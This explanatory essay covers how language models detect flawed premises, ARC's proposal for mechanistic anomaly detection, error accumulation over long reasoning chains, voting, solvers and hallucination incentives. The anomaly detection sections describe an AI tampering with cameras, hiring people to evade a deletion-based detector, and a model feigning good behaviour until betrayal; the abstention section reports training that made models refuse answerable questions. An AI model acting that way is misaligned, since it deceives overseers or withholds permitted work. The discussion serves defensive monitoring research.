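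They compared two ways of training this model and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and an algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more probable. The plain version rewards the model for answering complete questions correctly and abstaining on incomplete ones. The other, Judge-Then-Solve, also makes the model state whether the question is answerable before trying to solve it. If the model judges it unanswerable, it has to stop reasoning and say so.

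| Model and training | Detected the gap | Abstained | Abstained, given detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no extra training | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek, plain | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3, no extra training | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3, plain | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% |

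The figures in the last column are near-perfect partly because the required format leads straight from "unanswerable" to abstention. Detection is harder. A prompt that told the original Qwen3 model to check for missing information raised its detection rate to 72.8%, almost exactly the rate after Judge-Then-Solve training. The 91.7% for Qwen3 after plain training is also uncertain, because Gu and colleagues give its detection rate as 77.8% elsewhere in the paper, which would reduce the 91.7% to about 82%.

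Judge-Then-Solve also made the models too cautious. After training, DeepSeek answered 92.4% of complete questions, down from 100%. Its share of correct answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8%, and Qwen3's fell from 97.5% to 93.4%.

Abstaining isn't always the most useful response. For the train, a model could ask for the speed or answer that the distance is 3v, where v is the speed. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward of 1 for asking, 0.6 for a conditional answer like 3v and 0.3 for abstaining. The penalty was 0.3 for stating an assumption and then giving a definite answer, and 1 for silently inventing the missing fact. About 30% of the training questions lacked a premise.

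On 274 new questions with missing or conflicting premises, this training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 22.8 to 51.7. Training it instead only on complete questions, with rewards only for correct answers, lowered the score to 8.7. A larger Qwen3 model showed the same pattern, but Llama 3.1 8B's score rose slightly after answer-only training, from 3.3 to 6.2. These results depend partly on the scoring, which uses the same categories of behaviour as the training reward. On two other sets of unanswerable questions, scored only by counting refusals, Qwen3-8B showed no decline after answer-only training.

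The mix of training questions affects how much ordinary ability a model loses. In shorter training runs, raising the share of incomplete questions from 10% to 50% increased Qwen3-8B's score on them from 28.3 to 53.2 but lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5% to 82.1%.

### Sorting the misses

Gu and colleagues' figures also show how many misses are failures to report. If D is the detection rate and A is the abstention rate, the share of misses in which the model recognised the flaw but answered anyway is

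(D − A) / (1 − A)

For the untrained DeepSeek model this is (0.453 − 0.186)/(1 − 0.186), or about 33%. Comparable shares can be calculated for the mechanics test, where AI raters judged whether each reply stated the flaw. No human expert checked their judgments. The second row of the table covers 20 simpler pairs, each on a single topic in mechanics, with faults such as missing or contradictory data.

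| Models and test | Misses that stated the flaw |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, main mechanics pairs | 12 of 12 |
| The same three models, simpler mechanics pairs | 11 of 23 |
| Opus 4.8, main mechanics pairs | 8 of 23 |
| DeepSeek, untrained, missing information | About 33% |
| Qwen3, untrained, missing information | About 40% |
| Both, after Judge-Then-Solve | About 2% |

On the hard mechanics problems, all of the three recent models' misses were failures to report. On the simpler ones, about half of their misses didn't mention the flaw. One possible reason is that solving the hard problems usually requires calculating the quantity that exposes the flaw, such as the lift of the beam's end, whereas a model can answer a simpler problem with a formula that doesn't test the faulty premise.

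Some of the misses that don't mention the flaw are not failed inferences. A model might notice a conflict and leave it out of its reply, as may have happened in the tax study, or it might be able to draw the inference but not try. Opus 4.8 detected all 21 errors that Yang and Wang planted in worked solutions when asked to find them, but rejected only six of the 20 simpler problems with flawed premises when asked to solve them. With the form that offered "flawed" as an answer, it rejected all 30 of the main impossible problems and only two of their solvable twins, so it could evidently make the inferences missing from most of its original misses.

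Sonnet 5 made a different kind of mistake, which was clearly a failure of inference. On 14 of the 30 impossible problems, it ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it, as it did with the gauge reading. But Sonnet 5 rejected 15 of 16 impossible problems with the new form, though it also solved fewer of the valid ones and wrongly rejected two.

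## Using an explanation of a model to detect unusual causes of its behaviour

The flaws in the mechanics and tax problems were in the input. A model can also get from a normal-looking input to a normal-looking output in an unusual way. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging cases where a model's output has different internal causes than it had on trusted data. Paul Christiano proposed it in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is unrelated to the ARC puzzles and benchmarks mentioned earlier. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it has worked out internally.

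His main example is a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour, and people want to use its predictions to choose a plan that keeps the diamond safe. Usually the cameras show the diamond because it is there. But if a thief swapped it for a fake or tampered with the cameras, a good network would predict the same pictures. People can't tell from the pictures which of these happened, but they might be able to tell from how the network computed them.

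### From trusted cases to a new one

The proposal has four steps:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera and nobody has tampered with anything.
2. Find an explanation, π, of why the network's weights produce this prediction in those cases.
3. When the network predicts in a new case that the diamond will appear, test whether π accounts for that prediction too.
4. If it doesn't, flag the case.

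For a network that simulates physics, the explanation π might be that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one video frame to the next. If a thief replaces a diamond with a fake between two frames, the frames look the same but π no longer applies. "The network predicts a diamond because it was trained to be accurate" would not work as an explanation, because it is equally true when the diamond is fake. People don't need to understand π, since software would check it.

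f(x) is a number that describes the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear, and E[f] is its average over the trusted data. For a new input x*, the detector must determine how much of f(x*) − E[f] comes from the normal reasons. An input can pass or fail this test regardless of how unusual it looks.

A real network may have many reasons for the same prediction, and some trusted cases may involve tampering that nobody noticed. Christiano therefore sets a limit ε that is larger than the share of such cases. If reason k accounts for a share pₖ of the predictions, a set S of reasons is "plausibly good" when

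Σ pₖ (over k in S) ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N)

The detector flags a new case if some plausibly good set fails to explain it. With ε = 0.1%, for example:

| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share of trusted cases | Can a plausibly good set omit it? | A new case of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 95% | No | Accepted |
| A guard stopped the thief | 4.98% | No | Accepted |
| A trapdoor caught the thief | 0.01% | Yes | Flagged |
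| Someone tampered with the cameras | 0.01% | Yes | Flagged |

The third result is a false alarm. The method detects tampering only because tampering is rare, so it also flags legitimate causes of the model's behaviour that are equally rare.

### What the detector has to work out

The third step requires deduction, because the detector has to derive what π implies for an input nobody has examined. One of Christiano's suggested experiments illustrates this with the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which a small pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. One sensor is at position (25, 25) and another at (75, 75). In every trusted case where the second sensor registers a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled between them. In a new case, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart.

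A detector that has only the regularity "the second sensor responds 200 steps after the first" will accept the coincidence. If it has the rule for gliders, it can derive that the glider should be near (50, 50) after 100 steps. If the network simulates the grid, the detector can check whether the network represents a glider there.

Limited inference can also cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a single glider makes the crossing while some unfamiliar debris sits in a far corner of the grid. To accept this case, the detector has to infer that the debris never touches the glider. If it can't, it has to either flag the case or ignore all debris, including debris that does affect the glider.

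Some pairs of causes may be very hard to tell apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a random number a smaller than n, and n passes if dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes for every a, but so do some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. A program that runs only this test goes through the same steps and gives the same result for both kinds of number. Factoring a number reveals which kind it is, but nobody knows a fast way to factor very large numbers. Better primality tests do separate the two kinds, but the example still shows that a detector with the wrong method or too little time can miss a real difference in causes.

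David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, describes another case in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A slow, trusted model T and a fast, untrusted model U solve the same tasks, and the detector must detect when U departs from what T would do, in no more time than U takes to run. In chess, for example, T might search every line of play to the end, which takes exponential time, and U might be a strong neural network. The two often choose the same move. But Matolcsi can't imagine how to match the parts of T's search to activations in U, so he sees no way to explain why they agree or to detect when U plays badly on purpose.

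### False alarms and the search for tampering

Matolcsi also expects many false alarms. If a thief sent a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond, and the AI guarding it built its own swarm to shoot them down, the diamond would be safe. But the detector might still raise an alarm, because nothing like this happened in the trusted cases. He suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill would set it off, whereas his former colleagues expected false alarms only in stranger situations. He concedes that the disagreement is hard to state precisely because nobody has a working algorithm. Another ARC researcher, replying to his criticisms, counted false alarms among the most serious.

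Christiano had anticipated this problem and suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If a new defence works, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond, as they did in the trusted cases, but if a thief tampers with both, they agree for another reason. The detector would therefore test whether the agreement still depends on the diamond, regardless of how the diamond was kept safe. ARC put this idea aside until it had a clearer account of what an explanation is.

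A later idea relies on tampering being fragile. It involves deleting some of the AI's planned actions and having the network predict the camera pictures again. If the AI planned to defend the diamond honestly, the deletion may let the thief escape with it, but all the cameras will then show an empty vault. If the AI planned to tamper with two cameras, deleting one of those actions will make the cameras disagree.

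It is hard to try every subset of a plan's actions, because a plan with n actions has 2ⁿ subsets, which is more than a billion for 30 actions. Matolcsi isn't very worried about this, because he expects that an efficient search could avoid trying them all. In the example with two cameras, it would be enough to delete one action at a time, which takes n predictions.

His other objections are harder to answer. An honest AI might stop a thief from tampering with any of the cameras. Deleting half of its actions would let the thief tamper with some of them, which would then disagree with the rest, so the detector would flag the honest plan. ARC acknowledges this weakness and had no solution when he wrote. A dishonest AI could also hire people to do all the tampering. Deleting its instruction to them might then remove all of the tampering and leave no contradiction for the detector to find.

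The detector could also miss a model that behaves well in training only because this helps it gain power, then betrays its users when that helps more. Christiano hopes to detect the change by what the model's answers depend on. In training, the answers vary with what the model believes, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, but in a betrayal they vary with its strategy. Matolcsi replies that the model has the same reason throughout, to gain power. If "the usual reason" is defined broadly enough to include that, the detector misses the betrayal, and if it is defined too narrowly, harmless novelties cause false alarms. Whether Christiano or Matolcsi is right depends on how finely an explanation separates the steps of the model's calculation, which the proposal doesn't yet specify.

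### Facts that may resist explanation

Matolcsi is most concerned about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training text. The full explanation involves an American election, which studying the weights won't reveal, so a detector has to accept the pairing as a brute fact. But if it also accepts "this model behaves well when asked" as a brute fact, it can't detect a model that is only pretending to behave well. Matolcsi doesn't know how to decide which facts a detector should accept without explanation.

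The hardest facts for such a detector are those that follow from a rule the network never learned. A network might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding any theory that connects them. If the search for explanations rewards finding the connection, it could use an enormous amount of computation to rediscover Newton's law, which the network doesn't use. If it doesn't, the two facts remain separate, unexplained regularities. Matolcsi worries that the search would run out of computing time on such connections before it reached anything relevant to deception.

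A researcher who had returned to ARC, probably Christiano, replied to this objection in a 2026 comment. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director describes coming back to lead it, and Christiano's profile at MATS, a research training programme, lists him as ARC's executive director.

The reply departs from part of ARC's earlier view. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* allowed that the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess might be a regularity with no further explanation. The returning researcher now holds that ARC should explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, it should be possible to calculate from a chess network's weights how much losing its queen reduces its chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than by playing a series of games. ARC would have to measure only facts about data from an unknown source, such as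 how often "Obama" follows "Barack".

On this view, the method selects the simplest facts about the data from which the model's behaviour follows, so nobody has to specify in advance what counts as a fact about the data and what counts as the network's own calculation. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself and so is a poor candidate for a basic fact. This answer is reasonable in principle, but it makes the task much larger, as the researcher admits. ARC has also not tested whether facts about real data can be separated from a network's own calculations in this way.

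### Estimates with a computation budget

The reply also changes what an explanation is for. ARC used to imagine an estimator G(X | π), which uses an explanation π to estimate a quantity X, such as how often a model makes a certain error. It now imagines a family of estimators,

Gₘ(X | π)

where m is the amount of computation allowed. If a network's weights are random, π can be empty. If training has given them structure, π has to describe that structure, and for a network with a trillion weights it might be about as long as the network. Unimportant details don't need to be in π, because the estimator can work them out when it needs them. ARC therefore no longer expects to have to decide in advance which facts deserve an explanation.

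The budget m makes explicit how much the detector can infer, much as algorithmic knowledge does for a reasoner. With the same π, a detector with a small budget may miss a consequence that it would find with a larger one.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by a member of ARC, illustrates how such estimators differ from ordinary sampling. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of +40. Sampling gives an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. ARC's kind of estimator starts from the assumptions that the scores balance and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. It gives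 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Mathematicians have proved the first of these assumptions but not the second.

A deceptive model could behave well in every test and badly elsewhere, so ARC wants to avoid assuming that unseen cases resemble tested ones. It has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network on random inputs more efficiently than sampling does, but this result is about accuracy averaged over networks with random weights. According to the same account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of a network with structure.

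It also describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan that is mostly on hold. Nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. In 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called finding explanations the main technical risk and expected progress within six months on checking whether they apply to particular cases. *Returning to ARC* gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, while Matolcsi put the chance near zero.

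### Detectors tested so far

Johnston and colleagues tested simpler detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), using models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. For example, a model might answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and make systematic mistakes when it mentions Bob. The two causes of the model's answers are known, so researchers can check whether a detector distinguishes them.

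Johnston and colleagues trained detectors on the models' internal features in one setting, then used them to flag cases in another setting that differed substantially from the first. They tried many kinds of features and rules for scoring how unusual a case was. Some detectors separated the two kinds of case well on some tasks, but none worked well across all models and tasks.

These detectors don't use an explanation of the model. A simple scoring rule might measure how far a case's activations lie from their average on trusted cases. This can reveal that something in the network has changed, but it doesn't work out what the usual cause implies for the new case. The detector could therefore flag a large but harmless change in the activations and miss a small one that matters. Functional attribution, a method presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, relies on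 estimates of influence and also doesn't derive consequences from an explanation. Good results from either approach would help with monitoring models but wouldn't show that ARC's proposal works.

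## How inferential limits affect reliability over many steps

A detector working out what an explanation implies can make a mistake at any step, and so can a model that is planning, calculating or writing a long program. In many of these tasks, one wrong step spoils everything that depends on it. In the simplest case, each step is right with probability p, regardless of what happened earlier, and nothing repairs a mistake. The chance of getting all n steps right is then pⁿ.

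| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column comes from setting pⁿ equal to a target s and solving for n:

H(s) = ln s / ln p

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests with short questions understate progress. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a single-step score, but it makes the chain of steps a model can manage ten times longer.

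In a real chain of steps, a model may detect and correct its own mistakes. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten, its effective accuracy is 99.9% per step, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Steps also differ in difficulty. If a model always gets 99 trivial steps right and one other step wrong, its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it never completes the chain correctly. In general, for the same average accuracy, a chain is less reliable when accuracy varies from step to step.

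Errors can also cause further errors, so that they come in bursts. If each burst contains ten mistakes, average accuracy can still be 99%, but 100 steps contain only 0.1 bursts on average, so about 90% of runs have no mistakes. The errors after the first one matter only when a task tolerates a few mistakes or gives the model a chance to recover.

### Comparing two time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes time horizons like those of Ward and colleagues, but for tasks in which models may write out their reasoning. Besides the 50% horizon, it gives an 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five. If models failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, the ratio between the two would be the same for every model:

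H(0.5) / H(0.8) = ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1

In 2026, METR published a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The 50% horizon is therefore at least 5.2 times the 80% horizon. If the failure rate were constant and matched the 80% figure, the 50% horizon would be only about 9 hours 40 minutes.

The model's success rate seems to fall more slowly with length than the simple model predicts. It may recover from mistakes during long tasks, or a task that takes a person twice as long may not involve twice as many risky steps. Differences in difficulty between tasks could also explain the slower decline. Suppose a model errs on 0.2% of steps in half of its tasks and on 2% of steps in the other half. Its overall success rate is 80% at about 22 steps and 50% at about 90, a ratio of 4.1, even though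 the failure rate is constant within each task. The longer tasks it completes are mostly from the easier half.

The ratio also depends on how METR analyses its data. METR fits the same kind of curve as Ward and colleagues, and for any such curve the ratio is 4^(1/b), where b is how steeply accuracy falls. A ratio of 5.2 means b is about 0.84. The ratio summarises the slope across the whole set of tasks and isn't a separate observation of how errors accumulate within a single task.

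METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Since the 50% figure is a lower bound at the edge of that range, the true ratio could be well above 5.2. The comparison gives reason to doubt that models fail at a constant rate, but it can't show which explanation is right.

### Carrying out a given plan

A long task usually requires a model to decide what to do, know the relevant facts and carry out each step. Sinha and colleagues isolated the execution of steps by supplying the plan and the knowledge. They put the knowledge in the prompt, as a dictionary that gives each of a set of common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they supply the plan as one or more words, and the model looks up the words' numbers and adds them to a running total.

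In the first experiment, Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights received one word per turn and had to give the new total immediately. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake, so its accuracy over those turns must have averaged about 95.5% at most. With a steady accuracy of 99%, its chance of having made no mistakes would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

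Sinha and colleagues suspected that accuracy falls partly because models' earlier mistakes remain in their input. To test this, they rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's previous totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. It fell further as they added more errors. They call this further drop self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

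Larger models handled long text better. When the record was correct, three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed so early. Sinha and colleagues counted a run as successful only if it contained no mistakes, and before the first mistake the record contains no errors for the model to imitate. Self-conditioning does explain why runs tend to get worse after a first mistake, which matters most in tasks where the model could otherwise recover.

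Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong, possibly because their written reasoning didn't refer to those answers. Deleting older turns from the prompt helped models that don't reason first, but this works only when the latest total contains everything needed for the next step. Asking models to recheck their totals was less successful. It helped Gemma3 models at first but then filled their context window, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often failed at the check itself, sometimes because of arithmetic mistakes.

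Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. These are the largest numbers of words that models from 2025 could look up and add with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Words added in one turn |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering immediately | 6 at most |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

If GPT-5's errors were independent, its score would imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps. But addition is a relatively easy test, because the numbers can be added in any order and partly in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore also had models multiply a series of 2 × 2 matrices, where order matters. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but did far better with it.

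These results bear on the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi. The models in that study followed the right procedure for many moves before going wrong, and Sinha and colleagues conclude that they failed in execution, not planning. Their own experiment shows that execution alone can produce such failures, but not that it is the main problem in ordinary work. They also reviewed failed runs from three more realistic tests of AI agents and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. But they counted cases in which an agent kept repeating a mistake, and an agent might do that because it couldn't find a better action.

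### Voting on every step

If a model's mistakes are random, asking it the same question several times and taking the most common answer will remove most of them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They split the task into single moves and gave each one to a separate run of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each prompt contained the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position.

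For each move, the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability p and always competes with a single wrong one, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect run:

| Votes ahead required (k) | 99% accuracy per answer | 99.9% accuracy per answer |
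|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effectively zero | Effectively zero |
| 2 | Effectively zero | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | Almost 100% |

Requiring a lead of one more vote can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success, because each vote in the lead multiplies the odds against a wrong answer by about 100 or 1,000. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs slightly more than ten times as much compute. But the steps have to be small, because two runs that each produced a long series of moves would rarely agree on all of them, and the compute needed would grow exponentially with the length of the series.

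With k = 3, the system made every move correctly. Meyerson and colleagues had first measured the error rates of several models on samples of moves, and found that the rates hardly changed as they added disks. This fits the idea that a short, fresh prompt prevents the decline that Sinha and colleagues saw. *LEAD* (2026) also describes giving a model only the current position as a way to stop errors from building up in its context. But a model that sees only the current position can't notice that an earlier move was wrong.

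Voting fails when the same mistake keeps recurring. In the full run, the first two answers were both wrong on more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding these answers did little to lower the average error rate, but it removed many of the repeated errors.

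If the model is wrong more often than right, voting makes its answers less accurate. With p = 0.4 and k = 3, the formula gives the correct answer a 23% chance of winning. A model that misunderstands a rule will misapply it every time, so its votes will agree. Repeated runs likewise revealed few of the contradictions in the tax cases described earlier.

Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly on their addition task. Their models voted on each new total without written reasoning and with the whole conversation still in the prompt, so errors in the votes may have had the same causes. Meyerson and colleagues, by contrast, had removed many of these causes.

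The million moves also required no planning, because the prompt supplied a strategy that determines each move from the current position. People had decided in advance what counted as a step. The result is strong evidence that an error-prone model can reliably apply a known rule a million times. It does not show how many useful tasks people or models can divide into steps this small, uniform and easy to compare.

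### Leaving the deduction to a solver

A logic solver such as Z3 makes voting on deductions unnecessary because it applies the rules of logic exactly to whatever the language model translates for it. To test whether Ann is an elpit, the model would encode the four original lines and add "Ann is not an elpit". The solver finds that the five statements can't all be true, which proves that Ann is an elpit if the original four are true. It should also check that those four are consistent, since any conclusion follows from contradictory premises.

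In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to use Z3 in this way. A model can call Z3 several times, reading the result or error message and revising its program before it answers. To make training data, they had another model attempt each problem, usually three times, and kept the attempts that reached the right answer with a working program based on the facts in the question. They trained the Qwen models first to imitate these attempts and then to prefer them to weaker ones.

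Each model attempted 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks four times:

| Model size | Correct per attempt, before → after training | Correct on all four attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 85.6% → 97.0% | 64.1% → 91.7% |
| 9 billion | 94.8% → 97.7% | 85.8% → 93.4% |
| 27 billion | 99.1% → 99.5% | 97.7% → 98.6% |

The models had access to the Z3 solver both before and after training, so the table measures the benefit of learning to use it, not of having it. The gain was large for the smallest model and slight for the largest, and it was greatest on logic puzzles. On ProofWriter, a set of deduction problems, the smallest model got all four attempts right on 7.4% of problems before training and 92.6% after.

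If the errors of the untrained 4-billion-weight model were independent and equally likely on every problem, it would get all four attempts right about 54% of the time (0.856⁴ ≈ 0.54). It actually did so 64.1% of the time, so its mistakes were concentrated on certain problems, which limits how much repeated attempts can help.

The 97.0% figure warrants some caution because Ganguly and colleagues also report a separate comparison on five of the harder benchmarks, where the trained 4-billion-weight model was right in only 60.3% of attempts. Those five are also in the main set of 37. If each benchmark contributed about 200 problems, even perfect scores on the other 32 would bring the overall average to only about 94.5%. The two comparisons must have used different problems or conditions.

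A solver removes errors of deduction, but the model can still mistranslate the problem. Suppose it encodes "Every blick is a crome" as "Every crome is a blick". Z3 will report that the premises don't establish that Ann is an elpit, which is true of the encoded premises but not of the original ones. If a program breaks the rules of the formal language, it produces an error message, and the model can fix it. Training reduced the share of such failed calls from 41.3% to 19.0% for the smallest model. But a program that runs may omit a premise or reverse a rule without producing any warning. Ganguly and colleagues check whether programs use the facts in the question, but concede that no automatic check can guarantee that a translation preserves the original meaning.

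### The claim of a fixed depth limit

Some researchers go further and propose that models have to use such tools beyond a certain length. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested 12 models on puzzles that involve rearranging a row of items into a target order by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Accuracy with written reasoning fell below 50% at a depth between 19 and 31, depending on the model.

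They describe the decline with an error rate that rises steadily along the chain. For GPT-4o, their fitted values amount to an error rate of 2% plus another 0.1 percentage points per step, which gives

P(no error in d steps) ≈ exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

This predicts accuracies of 78% at depth 10, 50% at depth 22 and 35% at depth 30. The measured accuracies were 78% at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30. With a constant error rate of 2%, accuracy would not fall to 50% until about depth 34. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Guo and colleagues fitted the values to the same data, but a statistical test also favoured a rising error rate over a constant one.

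On puzzles deeper than 20, they compared several ways of helping the models:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 17–42% correct |
| Encouragement to reason for longer | 0.6–1.2 points higher |
| Being told the smallest number of swaps | 3.6–6.9 points higher |
| Fine-tuning on shortest solutions (Llama 3.1 8B only) | 0.9 points higher |
| Access to an exact search program | 76–94% correct |

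The search program solves the whole puzzle, so the last row shows the most a tool could contribute. The remaining errors occurred when data passed between the model and the program, and included formatting and copying mistakes. The program helped at every depth, so the 50% point isn't where a tool starts to help. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the horizon as a guide to reliability. The depth limit also depends on the reliability required. For a 95% chance of an error-free run, GPT-4o's limit under the formula is between two and three steps.

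Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to the network's attention steps, which they think retrieve earlier information less precisely as the text gets longer. Their evidence is indirect. They propose that each step can carry less information as the chain grows, but haven't proved the connection. They rule out total capacity as the limit because they calculate that attention could distinguish far more states than the puzzles require. The change in attention they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors that their explanation requires.

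They also report that the horizon grows with the square root of the network's width. This trend is based on four models, two small and two large. A formula based on the total number of weights fits equally well. Among the other models, o3-mini had a longer horizon (31) than the larger o3 (29), which suggests that the way a model works matters as well as its architecture.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, makes the much stronger claim that there is a ceiling that can be calculated from a network's number of layers and its width, and that no amount of training can move. The published experiments don't support such a general conclusion. They include fine-tuning one small model on 5,000 examples, and they use a formula that omits the number of layers. The ceiling is also hard to reconcile with proofs that, for any problem in P, some setting of a transformer's weights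 can solve it by writing out enough steps. Those proofs don't guarantee that training will find the right weights, but a failed attempt on one model isn't enough to show that no training could.

Other experiments suggest that the limit depends on how a model does the work. GPT-5 added more than 2,000 numbers in one turn, although its task was easier to do in parallel. Meyerson and colleagues' much weaker model tracked the disks through a million moves because each move had its own prompt. Both results are consistent with a decline within one long chain of reasoning, but together they make it unlikely that 19 to 31 steps is a general limit on exact work by transformers.

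### Answering when the computation fails

When a model can't complete a deduction, it may still give an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that ordinary training would produce some false answers even if the training data contained no errors. One cause it considers is that some answers are too hard to compute. For example, a model asked for the prime factors of the codebreaker's large number can output "I don't know" or two plausible numbers that are almost certainly wrong.

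The paper also blames the way most tests are scored. If a right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a guess can only help. A model trained or selected to score well on such tests will learn to guess. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering earns q − c(1 − q) points on average, so it should answer only when

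q > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of one point the threshold is 50%, and with three points it is 75%.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step deduction correctly. Under ordinary scoring, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, it should still answer, but if a wrong answer loses a point, it should decline. To make that choice, it has to estimate how reliable its reasoning is. Repeating the calculation may not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.
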